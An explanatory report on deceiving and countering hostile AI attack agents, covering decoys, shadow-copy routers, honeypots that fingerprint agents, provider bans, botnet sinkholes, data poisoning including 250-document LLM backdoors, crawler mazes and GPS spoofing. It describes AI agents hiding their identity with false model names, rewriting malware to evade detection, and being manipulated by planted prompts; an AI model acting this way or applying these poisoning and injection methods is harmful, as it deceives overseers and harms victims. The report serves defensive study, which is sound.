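AgentSnare's decoy took up about half of the agents' tool calls. Agents claimed to have completed their task 724 times, and 648 of those claims relied on evidence from the decoy. An agent that has recorded a success has less reason to go back to the real application.

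The consistency of the fake computer seems to matter more than the ability of the model that writes it. In a smaller test, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash exploited six of 15 applications when they had no defence. It exploited four when a stronger general model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote each reply without the stored record, and one when Luna had the record. It exploited none when the small trained model had the record, but a difference of one application in 15 is weak evidence that the small model is better than Luna.

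AgentSnare probably did better than AgentTrap partly because its attackers had a harder job. Without a defence, AgentTrap's agents found the real flaw almost every time, so there was little time to distract them. AgentSnare's agents succeeded in fewer than half of the pairings, even with three attempts of up to 200 tool calls each. A decoy that uses up half of those calls may be enough to prevent a difficult attack. But the agents never entirely stopped probing the real application, and some might have got through with a larger budget.

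### Moving the attacker to a copy

In November 2026, Roh and colleagues tested a design that removes this dependence on the agent's preferences. Once their system has identified an attacker, it sends all of the attacker's later requests to a shadow copy, an isolated clone of the application. An agent that abandons the decoys and tries to return to the real application still reaches the copy.

The idea dates back to at least 2005, when Anagnostakis and colleagues proposed shadow honeypots, in which a detector picks out unusual traffic and sends it to a closely monitored copy of the service. In 2014, Araujo and colleagues proposed honey-patches. A honey-patch fixes a flaw but also detects attempts to exploit it and moves the attacker into a decoy that supplies false information. Roh and colleagues credit both designs, but theirs needs neither a specially trained detector nor a patch for the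 particular flaw, because a language model analyzes the application beforehand and predicts where an attacker is likely to strike.

Two Claude agents plan the decoys before any attack. One reads the application's code, tests a private copy and lists up to ten likely points of attack. The other uses that list to design fake pages, fake endpoints and planted credentials. Planning took about 7 to 16 minutes per application and cost a little over $2. During an attack, a router applies the finished plan using fixed rules, without calling a language model.

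Suppose ARTEX first requests the home page. The router has no information about this visitor, so it passes the request to the real application. ARTEX then starts guessing page names. Once five requests out of twenty are for pages that do not exist, the router marks the visitor as suspect but still sends its ordinary requests to the real application. Next, ARTEX enters a database command into a search form that the planning agent had listed as a likely point of attack. The router now treats the visitor as a confirmed attacker and sends that request to the shadow copy, so the command never reaches the real database. All new requests from ARTEX then go to the copy too.

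A visitor who uses a planted credential or opens a fake page also counts as a confirmed attacker, even if they were not a suspect before. The router delays its deceptive replies by two to four seconds, which slows the attack a little.

Roh and colleagues tested the router on 40 applications from CVE-Bench, a collection of real published flaws, and on 20 new applications they had prepared. For each attacker, they recorded one run per application with the defence and one without.

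| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | Real application compromised, with the router | Exploit worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The researchers had designed the defence using observations of Opus 4.8 on the same 40 tasks, so the fall from 26 to five may overstate how well it works. The new tasks are a fairer test. In the middle row, only 31 of the 40 defended runs were valid. ARTEX broke the rules by using a web tool in seven of the others, and setup failed in the other two. The seven invalid attacks did not compromise the real application either.

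Across both sets of tasks, 30 applications that ARTEX had compromised without the defence also had a valid run with it. The router failed on none of them, which is statistically consistent with a true failure rate of up to 11.6%.

The last column shows that the router redirected many of ARTEX's exploits to the clone without stopping them. The clone has the same flaws as the original, so an exploit that works on one will normally work on the other. ARTEX broke into the clone on 26 of the 60 tasks, while the real application stayed intact. If the deception had simply confused ARTEX, its exploits should have failed on both.

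Diverting the attacker to a copy of the target has some advantages over turning it away. The defender can watch a working exploit and learn which flaw to fix, while the attacker may not realise that anyone has noticed. The attacker's operator may also receive a false report. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, including some with a more elaborate version of the defence, although Opus 4.8 never did so in 80. But Roh and colleagues did not test a router that returned an error to confirmed attackers, which might have protected the real applications just as well without the expense of running a second copy.

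The test applications contained only invented secrets, but a company copying a real customer database would have to replace the records with convincing fake data, or the attacker would get the real ones. The copy also needs to look like the original from the inside. In seven runs, ARTEX's commands or their output contained an internal name that marked the system as a copy, though there is no sign that ARTEX recognized what the name meant.

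The real application is still exposed until confirmation. In the tests, the router typically confirmed ARTEX after five or six requests, in less than half a minute. Before then, requests carrying attack code reached the real application in two of the 31 valid runs on the CVE-Bench tasks, but none of them succeeded. No such requests reached it in the runs on the new tasks.

Part of the reason is that ARTEX explored so widely. The planning agent had listed the part of the application with the real flaw in only 22 of 39 plans. When the agent missed it, ARTEX usually revealed itself somewhere else first. In one run, ARTEX sent more than 31,000 requests to a nonexistent upload page before opening a decoy. An attacker that already knew the flaw would not need to explore, so if the planning agent had missed that flaw, the first request carrying the exploit could go straight to the real application.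 The framework that Google described in November, which derives exploits from security patches, might attack this way.

Roh and colleagues also tested a stricter version of the router. It treats a suspect as a confirmed attacker after 20 further requests, and replaces any response that would reveal the real secret. It also uses a language model to add decoys during an attack. With this version, Opus 4.8 compromised one application instead of five, but the difference could be due to chance.

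The design is most vulnerable to an attacker that changes its address. In the experiments, all of the attacker's traffic came through one channel, so the router never had to match requests to a visitor. On the internet, it would have to do this using something like an address or a login session. ARTEX's users already make it reconnect from new addresses. If it did so here, the router would treat it as a new visitor and send it back to the real application.

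The router would still confirm the new visitor as an attacker at once if it used a planted credential it had found earlier, or sent its exploit to one of the points of attack on the planning agent's list. But if the flaw was not on the list, the attacker could have perfected an exploit on the shadow copy and could then use it on the real application.

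## Using the attacker's traces and communications

An attacking agent can easily change its address, but its model and harness are harder to disguise because they affect what it writes and how long it waits for a reply. It also needs connections to its model and its operator, and others can sometimes close or take over those connections.

### Recognising an agent

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) was one of the first attempts to count AI agents attacking machines on the open internet. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, set up decoy servers at ten addresses in several countries. The servers appeared to run a vulnerable version of SSH, the standard program for logging in to a machine remotely.

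The researchers planted requests in the login banner, some files and the replies to common commands. The first request was to do something unusual, such as run a made-up command. Any visitor that complied got a second request, to reveal its original instructions. An ordinary attack script could not follow either request. A person could, but would need several seconds to read it and type a reply. GPT-4o agents in the laboratory usually replied within 1.7 seconds, so a visitor that complied quickly was probably an AI agent.

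In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight, or about one in a million, came from potential agents. One of the eight had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and complied with the first request, but never revealed its instructions. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was more likely a person who had followed the planted text. There could also have been more than eight agents, because the test missed any that ignored the text.

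Current agents rarely reveal their identity when planted text asks for it. Pasquini and colleagues tested such a request on five recent models, and no agent gave its own name in 30 runs. In the 21 runs with no other clue to the trap, every agent recognised the text as prompt injection, and 12 called the machine a honeypot because of it. They kept attacking but told their operators.

### Shibboleth

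Pasquini and colleagues built a system called Shibboleth, after the biblical word whose pronunciation gave away a speaker's origin. The agent has to supply identifying information to get something it is seeking, and the system plants no orders.

One of its traps poses as a server that holds passwords and keys for a group of electricity substations. To open a session, the agent must state which model it uses, a requirement the server presents as an ordinary connection setting. The server then asks for several short pieces of writing, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, the kind a company might require before changing its systems. It releases the bait credentials after accepting the last piece.

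Agents often give false names even when nobody has told them to. In 32% of runs, the agent gave at least one false name, usually the name of a retired model. An agent running on Grok-4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 69 different names and spellings, and gave its true name once. Shibboleth takes the first name that has the right format and is not on a list of common false names. This rule identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name given.

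If there is no valid name, Shibboleth identifies the model from the agent's writing. It counts sequences of two to five characters, gives less weight to those that are common in every text, and averages the results into a profile. It then picks the known model whose stored profile is closest. To add a new model, the defender only needs to record a few sample attacks.

The researchers tested 15 models in several harnesses, on seven kinds of task that included stealing credentials and leaving a way back in. Names and writing together identified the right model in 90–92% of runs on two traps, and accuracy stayed within a point of this when the classifier had never seen the agent's harness or type of task. The names alone were enough in 84–90% of runs across three traps, while the writing alone was right in only 36–54%. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so the writing is useful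 evidence, but a defender relying on it alone would often pick the wrong model.

The harness has little effect on what an agent writes, so Shibboleth uses a different trap to identify it. The trap imitates a system that distributes software updates, whose log exposes three credentials in different formats. Some harnesses hide part of a credential before the model reads it. Which credential the agent tries to use, and whether it is complete, therefore narrows down the possible harnesses.

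The trap also holds back one reply for 150 seconds. Some harnesses cancel the request at their time limit, and others let the model continue while the request is pending. Another sign is whether requests arrive together or one at a time. The researchers read the source code of about 20 harnesses before the test to work out what to expect.

These rules identified the right harness in 92% of runs across four harnesses. The strictest rules were never wrong, but they gave an answer in fewer than half of the runs. The other rules relied on signs that the model could have produced itself, for instance by setting its own time limit. Claude Code ran only with Opus 5, so the test cannot fully separate signs of the harness from signs of the model.

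Pasquini and colleagues then told six models to hide their identity and claim to be a particular other model. They gave the false name in 92% of runs. The name rule's accuracy fell from 95% to 8%, and the combined method did no better because it accepts any valid name. The writing classifier's accuracy fell only from 81% to 77%. This test used fewer models and a single task, so the classifier's figures are not comparable with the 36–54% in the main test.

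The researchers suggest trusting a name only if the defender has a writing profile for that model, which raised the combined accuracy from 8% to 79%. But the three false names in the test all belonged to models without a profile. An attacker could get around this rule by having the agent claim to be a common model that has a profile. The agents also weren't instructed to change how they wrote, and an attacker could use a second model to rewrite their text.

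### Which model, and whose

Knowing which model an attacker uses can help a defender choose a refusal trigger that works on it, and attacks that use the same combination of model and harness may be connected. But this information rarely identifies the person responsible, because a criminal, a spy and a legitimate tester could all run ARTEX with DeepSeek.

The skill of an attack used to help identify who was behind it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it is no longer a reliable clue, because individuals now run campaigns that would have needed a team of experts a year earlier. One espionage operation that targeted about 50 organisations had at least two undergraduates among its operators.

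Anthropic could learn such details because it could examine how the operators used its model. A victim usually can't learn them unless the attacker makes a mistake. Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a campaign in which an agent opened a file server in its operator's home directory, exposing the operator's access keys, target lists and session logs to the internet. Unit 42 traced the operator to Zhuhai, China, partly through activity on GitHub.

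The account that pays for the model can also point to the wrong person. Some attackers that Anthropic investigated used access keys stolen from its customers, so their activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Investigators therefore need evidence beyond the model, the harness and the account to identify an attacker.

### Closing the account

A provider can stop serving an attacker without knowing who they are. The best-documented case is GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group that told Claude it was doing authorised security testing. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building an exploit for it, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

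Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

The attacks were hard to detect because the group's software split each one into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked legitimate individually. Only the sustained pattern of activity revealed them. A provider can see such a pattern more easily than a victim can, because it can compare requests aimed at many targets.

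The bans took away the system that did most of the group's work, but they could not undo the break-ins. Anthropic found signs that the group had already handed its access to other teams for longer operations. The group's software recorded each attack's progress outside the model, so the group could probably have connected a different model and continued. Anthropic sees only the use of Claude, so it could not tell whether this happened.

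Bans are now routine. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its bans in that period. The number of bans does not show how many attackers returned with another account.

Stolen keys make it easier for an attacker to come back after being cut off, because revoking one key stops the attacker only until they switch to another. In spring 2026, according to Anthropic, a French-speaking activist ran a campaign against European political parties and media for a month entirely on stolen keys. The activist's software searched public files for keys, checked which ones worked and switched between them, so the malicious requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. Another attacker broke into an AI company's test system, took its keys and automatically began using them instead of his own.

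Attackers can also keep several AI providers in reserve. The operator that Unit 42 investigated mainly used DeepSeek, but had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. OpenAI had already disabled an account that it believed was part of the campaign, but this did little to hinder the operator. The operator carried out all the confirmed break-ins manually, including data theft from three organisations, so even a cut-off by every AI provider would not have prevented them.

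An attacker who downloads a model and runs it on private hardware has no account that a provider can close. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that capable attackers may choose open-source models for this reason. These attackers have to arrange their own computing power, and an intrusion as large as VAPOR PANDA's would take a lot of it. They also have to use less capable models, because the strongest ones are available only through their developers. If the attacker rents the hardware, the hosting company can still switch it off, but defenders may have no one to ask for a shutdown if the attacker owns the hardware and it is in a country that won't cooperate.

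### Taking over the command channel

With older malware, defenders have sometimes not just cut the connection to the attacker but used it to stop or remove the malware. The usual tool is a sinkhole, a server the defender controls that receives traffic meant for the attacker's command channel. What defenders can do this way depends heavily on the channel's design, as four cases show.

WannaCry was a worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself) that encrypted files for ransom. Starting on 12 May 2017, it hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Before encrypting anything, it tried to contact a long, meaningless web address and shut down if it got a reply. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that nobody owned the address and registered it to track the infections, without knowing that this would stop the worm.

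Hutchins needed no court order because anyone could buy the address. Buying it did not restore the files that WannaCry had already encrypted or fix the flaw that let the worm in, which stayed open until owners updated their machines. It also did not protect computers that could not reach the address directly, such as those on some company networks. Other versions of the worm soon appeared, and some used a different address or skipped the check.

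The second case, Coreflood, stole banking details through a botnet, a network of infected computers under one operator's control. The botnet had an estimated 2.3 million machines, according to CIO's *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI*, and they regularly contacted the operators' servers for commands. In April 2011 the US government seized five of those servers. It also took over 29 domain names, according to Dark Reading's *Coreflood Botnet An Attractive Target For Takedown For Many Reasons*. The Internet Systems Consortium, a nonprofit that maintains basic internet software, helped by writing a version of Coreflood's server program that could send only the command to stop.

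The infected machines obeyed because Coreflood did not check where its commands came from. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) reports that many newer botnets at the time already checked the source of their commands. The same operation would have failed against a botnet that accepted only commands signed with its operator's secret key.

A federal court issued a temporary restraining order in a civil lawsuit against 13 unidentified operators. The order let the government send the command without the computer owners' permission, and officials called it the first action of its kind in the country, according to eWeek's *FBI Shuts Down Coreflood Botnet, Zombies Transmitting Financial Data*. The court later extended the order with a preliminary injunction.

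To get that extension, prosecutors reported in the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) that daily contacts from infected machines in the United States fell by nearly 90% between 13 and 22 April. The stop command can explain only part of this, because contacts from abroad fell by more than 75% even though the substitute servers sent the command only to US machines. Without its real servers, Coreflood could not update itself, so antivirus companies had time to learn to recognise the latest version.

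The command limited the damage in the meantime. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could concentrate on repairs because the program had stopped sending out data. But Coreflood remained on the machines and ran again after every restart, so the servers had to keep sending the stop command. The government removed it only from the computers of identified victims who agreed in writing. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle* reports that it was eventually removed from 19,000 machines this way.

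In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a program criminals used to install other malware. Germany's federal police then used Emotet's own update channel to send infected machines a replacement program. The machines installed it as a normal update and from then on contacted only servers run by the police. On 25 April 2021, a date set in its code, the replacement deleted the entries that made Emotet start.

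The US Department of Justice said Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers over the preceding nine and a half months. Each country acted under its own law. The department stressed that foreign police had replaced the files on servers in their own territory, although the update then reached computers elsewhere. The operation did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed. Emotet returned in November 2021 with new servers and help from another botnet.

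PlugX, the last of the four, already contained a command that made it delete the files it had created, stop running and remove itself. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used this version to spy on governments, businesses and dissidents. The French security company Sekoia discovered its control server in September 2023, and French police had control of it by July 2024, according to Courthouse News.

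The FBI first tested the command to confirm that it worked, did not affect the computers' normal functions and did not collect their contents. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that a court issued nine warrants to use it, starting in August 2024. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Unlike the Coreflood victims, the owners did not have to consent, and the FBI told them afterwards through their internet providers. Because this version of PlugX also spread on USB drives, an infected drive could still reinfect a cleaned computer.

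### What AI agents share with older malware

AI agents share some of these weaknesses, but not the one that made Coreflood and PlugX easy to take over. An agent normally contacts its model over an encrypted connection that checks the provider's identity, so a defender cannot easily pose as DeepSeek and send the agent an order to stop. Redirecting DeepSeek's address to a sinkhole would also cut off all its legitimate customers. In the campaign Unit 42 investigated, the operator gave the agent its orders through a second channel, the messaging app Telegram. A defender would have the same problem there, so in both cases the company that runs the service has to act.

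The material an agent reads during an attack is another input that nobody authenticates. Prompt injection exploits the same kind of gap as the Coreflood command, but less reliably. Every infected machine that received Coreflood's stop command interpreted it the same way, while an agent may obey a planted order, ignore it or report it to its operator.

Losing the connection to its model can hurt an AI-driven operation as much as losing its servers hurt Coreflood. According to Anthropic, AI agents in one Russian espionage campaign checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. Antivirus companies could catch up with Coreflood because it had stopped changing, but they cannot do the same with malware that agents keep rewriting. Closing the accounts behind those agents would stop the rewriting until the group found another model.

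Some malware calls a language model from the victim's own machine. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported LAMEHUG, a program that it linked to the Russian military hacking group APT28. LAMEHUG sent written requests to a Qwen model hosted by Hugging Face and depended on the replies for the commands it used to collect information from the infected computer. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne found hundreds of access keys in samples of the program, presumably included so that it would keep working if Hugging Face revoked some.

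That November, Google reported an experimental program called PROMPTFLUX, which requested new versions of its own code from Google's Gemini model to avoid detection. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. A third program, PromptLock, used a downloadable OpenAI model to write ransomware scripts, so it required no account with an AI company. The security company ESET found it in August 2025 and first mistook it for criminal malware, but researchers at New York University had built it as a prototype. Malware of this kind can operate outside a provider's control, although the model still needs a machine powerful enough to run it. If that machine is a server elsewhere, the malware again has a command channel that the defender can look for.

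Agents that work in groups also send messages to one another, and a defender might use these to reach agents that never touch the defender's network. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari showed that a planted instruction can spread through a group if it tells each agent to copy the instruction into its output. ARTEX's shared record could carry a defender's text in a similar way, but nobody has published a test of this against a real attack framework. Agents can also use this route to warn one another. In the tests by Pasquini and colleagues, one agent noticed a planted request for its identity and ended its report by warning other agents that the server was a trap.

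## Poisoning the data a hostile system collects

The traps described so far work during an attack. A defender can also tamper with the data the attacker takes. Data poisoning means putting false or altered material into a collection so that whoever uses it later gets bad results.

The effect of poisoned data depends on what the collector does with it. If a company trains a model on the data, the model may learn something false and repeat the error to all its users. If a thief loads a stolen database into an AI system that looks up facts, only the people who use that system get wrong answers from it. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, can also waste resources collecting worthless pages, even if nobody uses them.

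### Nightshade

Researchers at the University of Chicago developed Nightshade for artists whose pictures AI companies collect without permission. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding et al., 2023) points out that image generators train on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures but learn each subject from far fewer. In one widely used set of 600 million pictures, over 92% of subjects each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000. Someone who wants to spoil a model's pictures of dogs has to outweigh only the training pictures of dogs and closely related subjects, which makes poisoning feasible despite the size of the training set.

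The crudest method is to caption pictures of cats as dogs. Poisoning a model this way took 500 to 1,000 pictures, and a standard filter that checks whether captions match their pictures caught 89% of them. Nightshade hides the mismatch inside the picture. It starts with real photographs of dogs whose captions are clearly about dogs, and uses an image generator to make typical pictures of cats. It then makes small changes to each dog photograph until a model's feature extractor, the part that turns a picture into numbers describing its content, gives nearly the same numbers as it does for a generated cat picture.

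If *x* is the dog photograph, *c* the cat picture, *F* the feature extractor and *δ* the change, Nightshade looks for the *δ* that minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(c)‖² + α · max(‖δ‖ − p, 0)

The first term measures the distance between the model's numerical representations of the altered dog picture and the cat picture. The second adds a penalty, weighted by *α*, if the change is more visible than the limit *p*. Altering one picture took about 94 seconds on a single graphics card.

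A person still sees a dog with a caption about a dog, but the model being trained receives a cat's features paired with the word "dog". After enough of these examples, it draws cats when a user asks for dogs. The researchers tested one model trained from scratch on a million pictures and three existing models updated with 100,000 new ones. With 50 poisoned pictures, the models drew the wrong thing 70–80% of the time, and with 200 the rate was above 84%. The poisoning also affected related words, so a user could not get around the problem by asking for a puppy.

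Those numbers are small partly because the training runs were small. For the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed was about 2% of the number of clean pictures related to the subject, and it rose in proportion. Dogs make up about 0.1% of a typical training set, or 600,000 pictures out of 600 million, so the same ratio would require at least 12,000 poisoned pictures of dogs. Updates to an existing model are easier to poison, since an update of 100,000 pictures would contain only about 100 clean pictures of dogs at the same 0.1%.

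An artist rarely knows which company will collect a picture, but the poison also worked on models other than the one used to make it, with success rates of 72–90%. Shan and colleagues tried several filters, which found fewer than half of the poisoned pictures. They argued that a better filter would still help artists, because a company that detected a poisoned picture would leave it out of training.

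### Removing the poison

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) undermines that argument because it can clean a poisoned picture as well as detect it. Anyone can download Nightshade, so the researchers could run it on ordinary pictures to produce as many before-and-after pairs as they needed. They used these pairs to train a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs only the change that Nightshade made.

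*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed measures how much information the recovered pattern contains, flags the picture as poisoned if the amount is above a threshold, and subtracts the pattern. This works because the pattern is more regular than the picture it is hidden in. LightShed detected 99.98% of the pictures treated with Nightshade and flagged no clean ones.

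A company can remove the poison from a picture and then train on it. The University of Cambridge reported that people had downloaded Nightshade and a related tool, Glaze, almost nine million times. A stronger version of either tool would not protect copies already online, so a collector can wait for a way to clean them.

Keeping a poisoning tool private may not be enough to protect pictures. It would withhold the training pairs that LightShed needs, but *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes an attack that cleans pictures with an existing image model, without such pairs.

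### A backdoor from 250 documents

Text models can be poisoned with surprisingly few documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) studies backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

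Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. With 250 of these in the training data, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the backdoor did not work. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

Nightshade needed more poison as the number of clean pictures grew, but here the amount of poison needed stayed nearly constant. A likely reason is that Nightshade's poisoned pictures compete with clean pictures of dogs, while ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so the model learns little about the trigger from it.

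A defender might therefore try to implant a backdoor in the models that attackers use and leave the trigger in a honeypot, but the study does not show that this would work. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and in a similar experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also controlled how many poisoned documents went into training, whereas a defender who publishes 250 poisoned documents does not know how many a company will collect and keep. The trigger would also have to work deep inside an attacking agent's context, where many of Tracebit's refusal triggers failed.

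Even a backdoor that survived would not work well against criminals. They mostly rely on models that AI companies train, so the defender would have to wait for a new release, and by then the criminals might have switched to another model. The backdoor would also be present for every legitimate user, and anyone who learned the trigger could use it against them. It would not discourage unauthorised collection either, because the model works normally without the trigger.

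The defender would have more control if a thief used stolen company documents to fine-tune a model (train an existing one further). Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But their examples were questions paired with answers, so fine-tuning on raw documents might give a different result.

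### Making a stolen database useless

Poison has a more direct effect when the thief's system looks facts up in the stolen data. *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes AURA, a method for protecting a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts such as which compound affects which gene. A company can connect such a graph to a language model, which retrieves the relevant facts before it answers a question. A thief can do the same on a private computer, where the owner never sees the answers and so cannot use them to prove the theft.

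AURA mixes false facts into the graph before anyone steals it. It first looks for the smallest set of entries that touches every link, so that a few additions can affect the whole graph. A program then invents false links that fit the graph's structure, and a language model invents false entries that fit its subject matter. AURA keeps the false items that change the model's answers most. Every item, true or false, has an encrypted tag. The owner's system reads the tags with a secret key and discards the false items before they reach the model.

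The researchers tested AURA on four public datasets with four language models. Without the key, the models gave wrong answers to 94–96% of the questions they had answered correctly from the original graph. With the key, every answer matched the one from the original graph, and answering took at most about 14% longer.

Cleaning the stolen copy helped the thief only a little. Two standard tests for odd entries together found 5.5% of the false facts. The researchers also gave the thief an unrealistic advantage, a cleaning program trained on the original graph. It removed 19.8% of the false facts, but the error rate fell only from 94.7% to 82.3%.

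AURA avoids the main drawbacks of poisoning a model's training data. The owner does not have to wait for anyone to train a model, and the false facts stay in a private database unless somebody steals it. Its main weakness is that the owner's running system has to use the key, so an intruder who controls that system might steal the key along with the graph, or just ask the system questions. Wang and colleagues assume the key stays secret.

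AURA also assumes that the thief has no experts who could check the facts, since a thief with such experts could build a graph without stealing one. That is reasonable for a large graph, but a thief interested in only a few facts could check those. AURA also leaves all the true facts in the stolen copy, so it offers little protection against a blackmailer who threatens to publish confidential records. If the thief sells the copy, its false facts could mislead an unsuspecting buyer, which could be dangerous if the graph is about drugs.

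### AI Labyrinth

A website owner can also try to waste a crawler's resources without giving it anything false. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced a system for this in *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025). At the time, AI crawlers were sending more than 50 billion requests a day to its network, just under 1% of all its web requests. When Cloudflare blocked the crawlers, their operators realized they had been noticed and changed their methods.

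Website owners can turn on Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, which adds hidden links to a site's pages when Cloudflare suspects that a visitor is an unauthorised crawler. The links lead to a maze of AI-generated pages, which Cloudflare creates and stores in advance so that it does not need to run a model for each visit. People cannot see the links, and Cloudflare does not show them to verified crawlers. A visitor that goes four links deep is very likely to be a program, so Cloudflare also uses the maze to identify crawlers and improve detection for its other customers.

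The pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the website. Cloudflare chose accurate material to avoid spreading misinformation, so a model trained on the pages should not learn anything false. Other traps lack this safeguard. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?* describes Nepenthes, which sends crawlers around an endless loop of links to meaningless data.

Cloudflare's announcement has no figures for how much the maze costs a crawler's operator, and the cost may be small. When an attacking agent is caught in Mantis's endless folders, its operator pays for a model to read each listing, but a crawler can download a page without running a model. Cloudflare also acknowledges that crawlers have learned to look for hidden links. The maze may therefore be more useful for identifying crawlers than for draining their resources.

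It is also debatable whether these crawlers are hostile. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask them to stay away, but compliance is voluntary, and *Scraping the Web?* reports that AI crawlers often ignore such requests. Owners have a real grievance. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Crawlers Are Reshaping The Web, Threatening Quality Of Online Information* (2026) describes websites losing visitors and income because AI tools take their content without sending readers back.

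An ordinary crawler downloads public pages without breaking in or changing anything, and search engines depend on crawling. A crawler that ignores a request to stay away is therefore much less clearly hostile than a program that steals passwords. Wasting its time seems proportionate, especially since a crawler trapped by mistake can leave and its operator can contact the site. The case for feeding it falsehoods is weaker, because other people may read them.

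### Organised poisoning

Some campaigners want to feed AI systems falsehoods. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, aims to get AI companies' crawlers to collect training data that makes the companies' models malfunction. Futurism reports that a source told The Register that Poison Fountain's members work for major US AI companies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group called r/poison, also created in January, had 46,000 followers by August. False information from such groups once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

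The campaigners' strongest argument is that AI companies cannot ignore data that damages their products as easily as they ignore a request to stay away. It is unclear whether the campaigners have damaged any major model. AI companies clean their data before training and rarely discuss attempts to poison it, so outsiders have little way of measuring the effect.

False pages can mislead AI search tools much faster. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an article that falsely named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. They had almost certainly looked the page up, because training a new model takes far longer.

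These cases mislead ordinary users, few of whom will notice. Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?* cites a study in which only 8% of people checked the facts in AI search answers. It also warns that companies can use the same methods, which campaigners promote as resistance, to damage a competitor's reputation. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that these methods can often manipulate models but doubts that they amount to resistance against the exploitation of creative work.

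A security team that published false technical information to mislead attackers' models would create the same problem. Other defenders search the web for details of flaws and patches, increasingly with AI tools, and they could act on the false information before any attacker did.

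## Deceiving hostile drones

Defenders need different false information to mislead a drone than to mislead an AI agent. Many drones get their position from satellites, their orders over a radio link and their view of a target from a camera. To deceive a drone, a defender first has to work out which of these it uses.

### False positions

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Europe's Galileo, let a receiver calculate its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, and their signals are so weak on arrival that a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. Jamming drowns them out with noise so that the drone gets no position, while spoofing replaces them with imitation signals that give it a wrong one. Spoofing works on ordinary civilian GPS because the signal contains nothing to prove that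 it came from a satellite.

A University of Texas team tried this on a flying drone at a US missile range in June 2012. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes how the team set its own drone, an unmodified model similar to those police used, to hover about 18 metres above the ground, then transmitted false signals from a hill 620 metres away. These matched the real signals to within a few metres at the drone's position, so the receiver switched to them without a sudden jump. The false signals then showed the drone drifting away from its hovering point, and the autopilot corrected by flying in the opposite direction. In the last three tests, the signals indicated that the drone was rising, so it dropped towards the ground.

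The drone also had an altimeter and motion sensors, but its software combined their readings with the GPS data, so a false vertical speed was still enough to distort its estimate of its height.

A safety pilot had to stop the drone from drifting out of control. Once the false signals had taken over the receiver, the autopilot could no longer correct its own errors, so the person running the transmitter had to steer. To do that, the operator must always know the drone's true position to within metres and have a good idea of where it is meant to go and how its autopilot will react. Shepard and colleagues concluded that it is easy to make a drone crash this way but hard to fly it precisely. Precise control would be harder still with a hostile drone moving fast on an unknown route.

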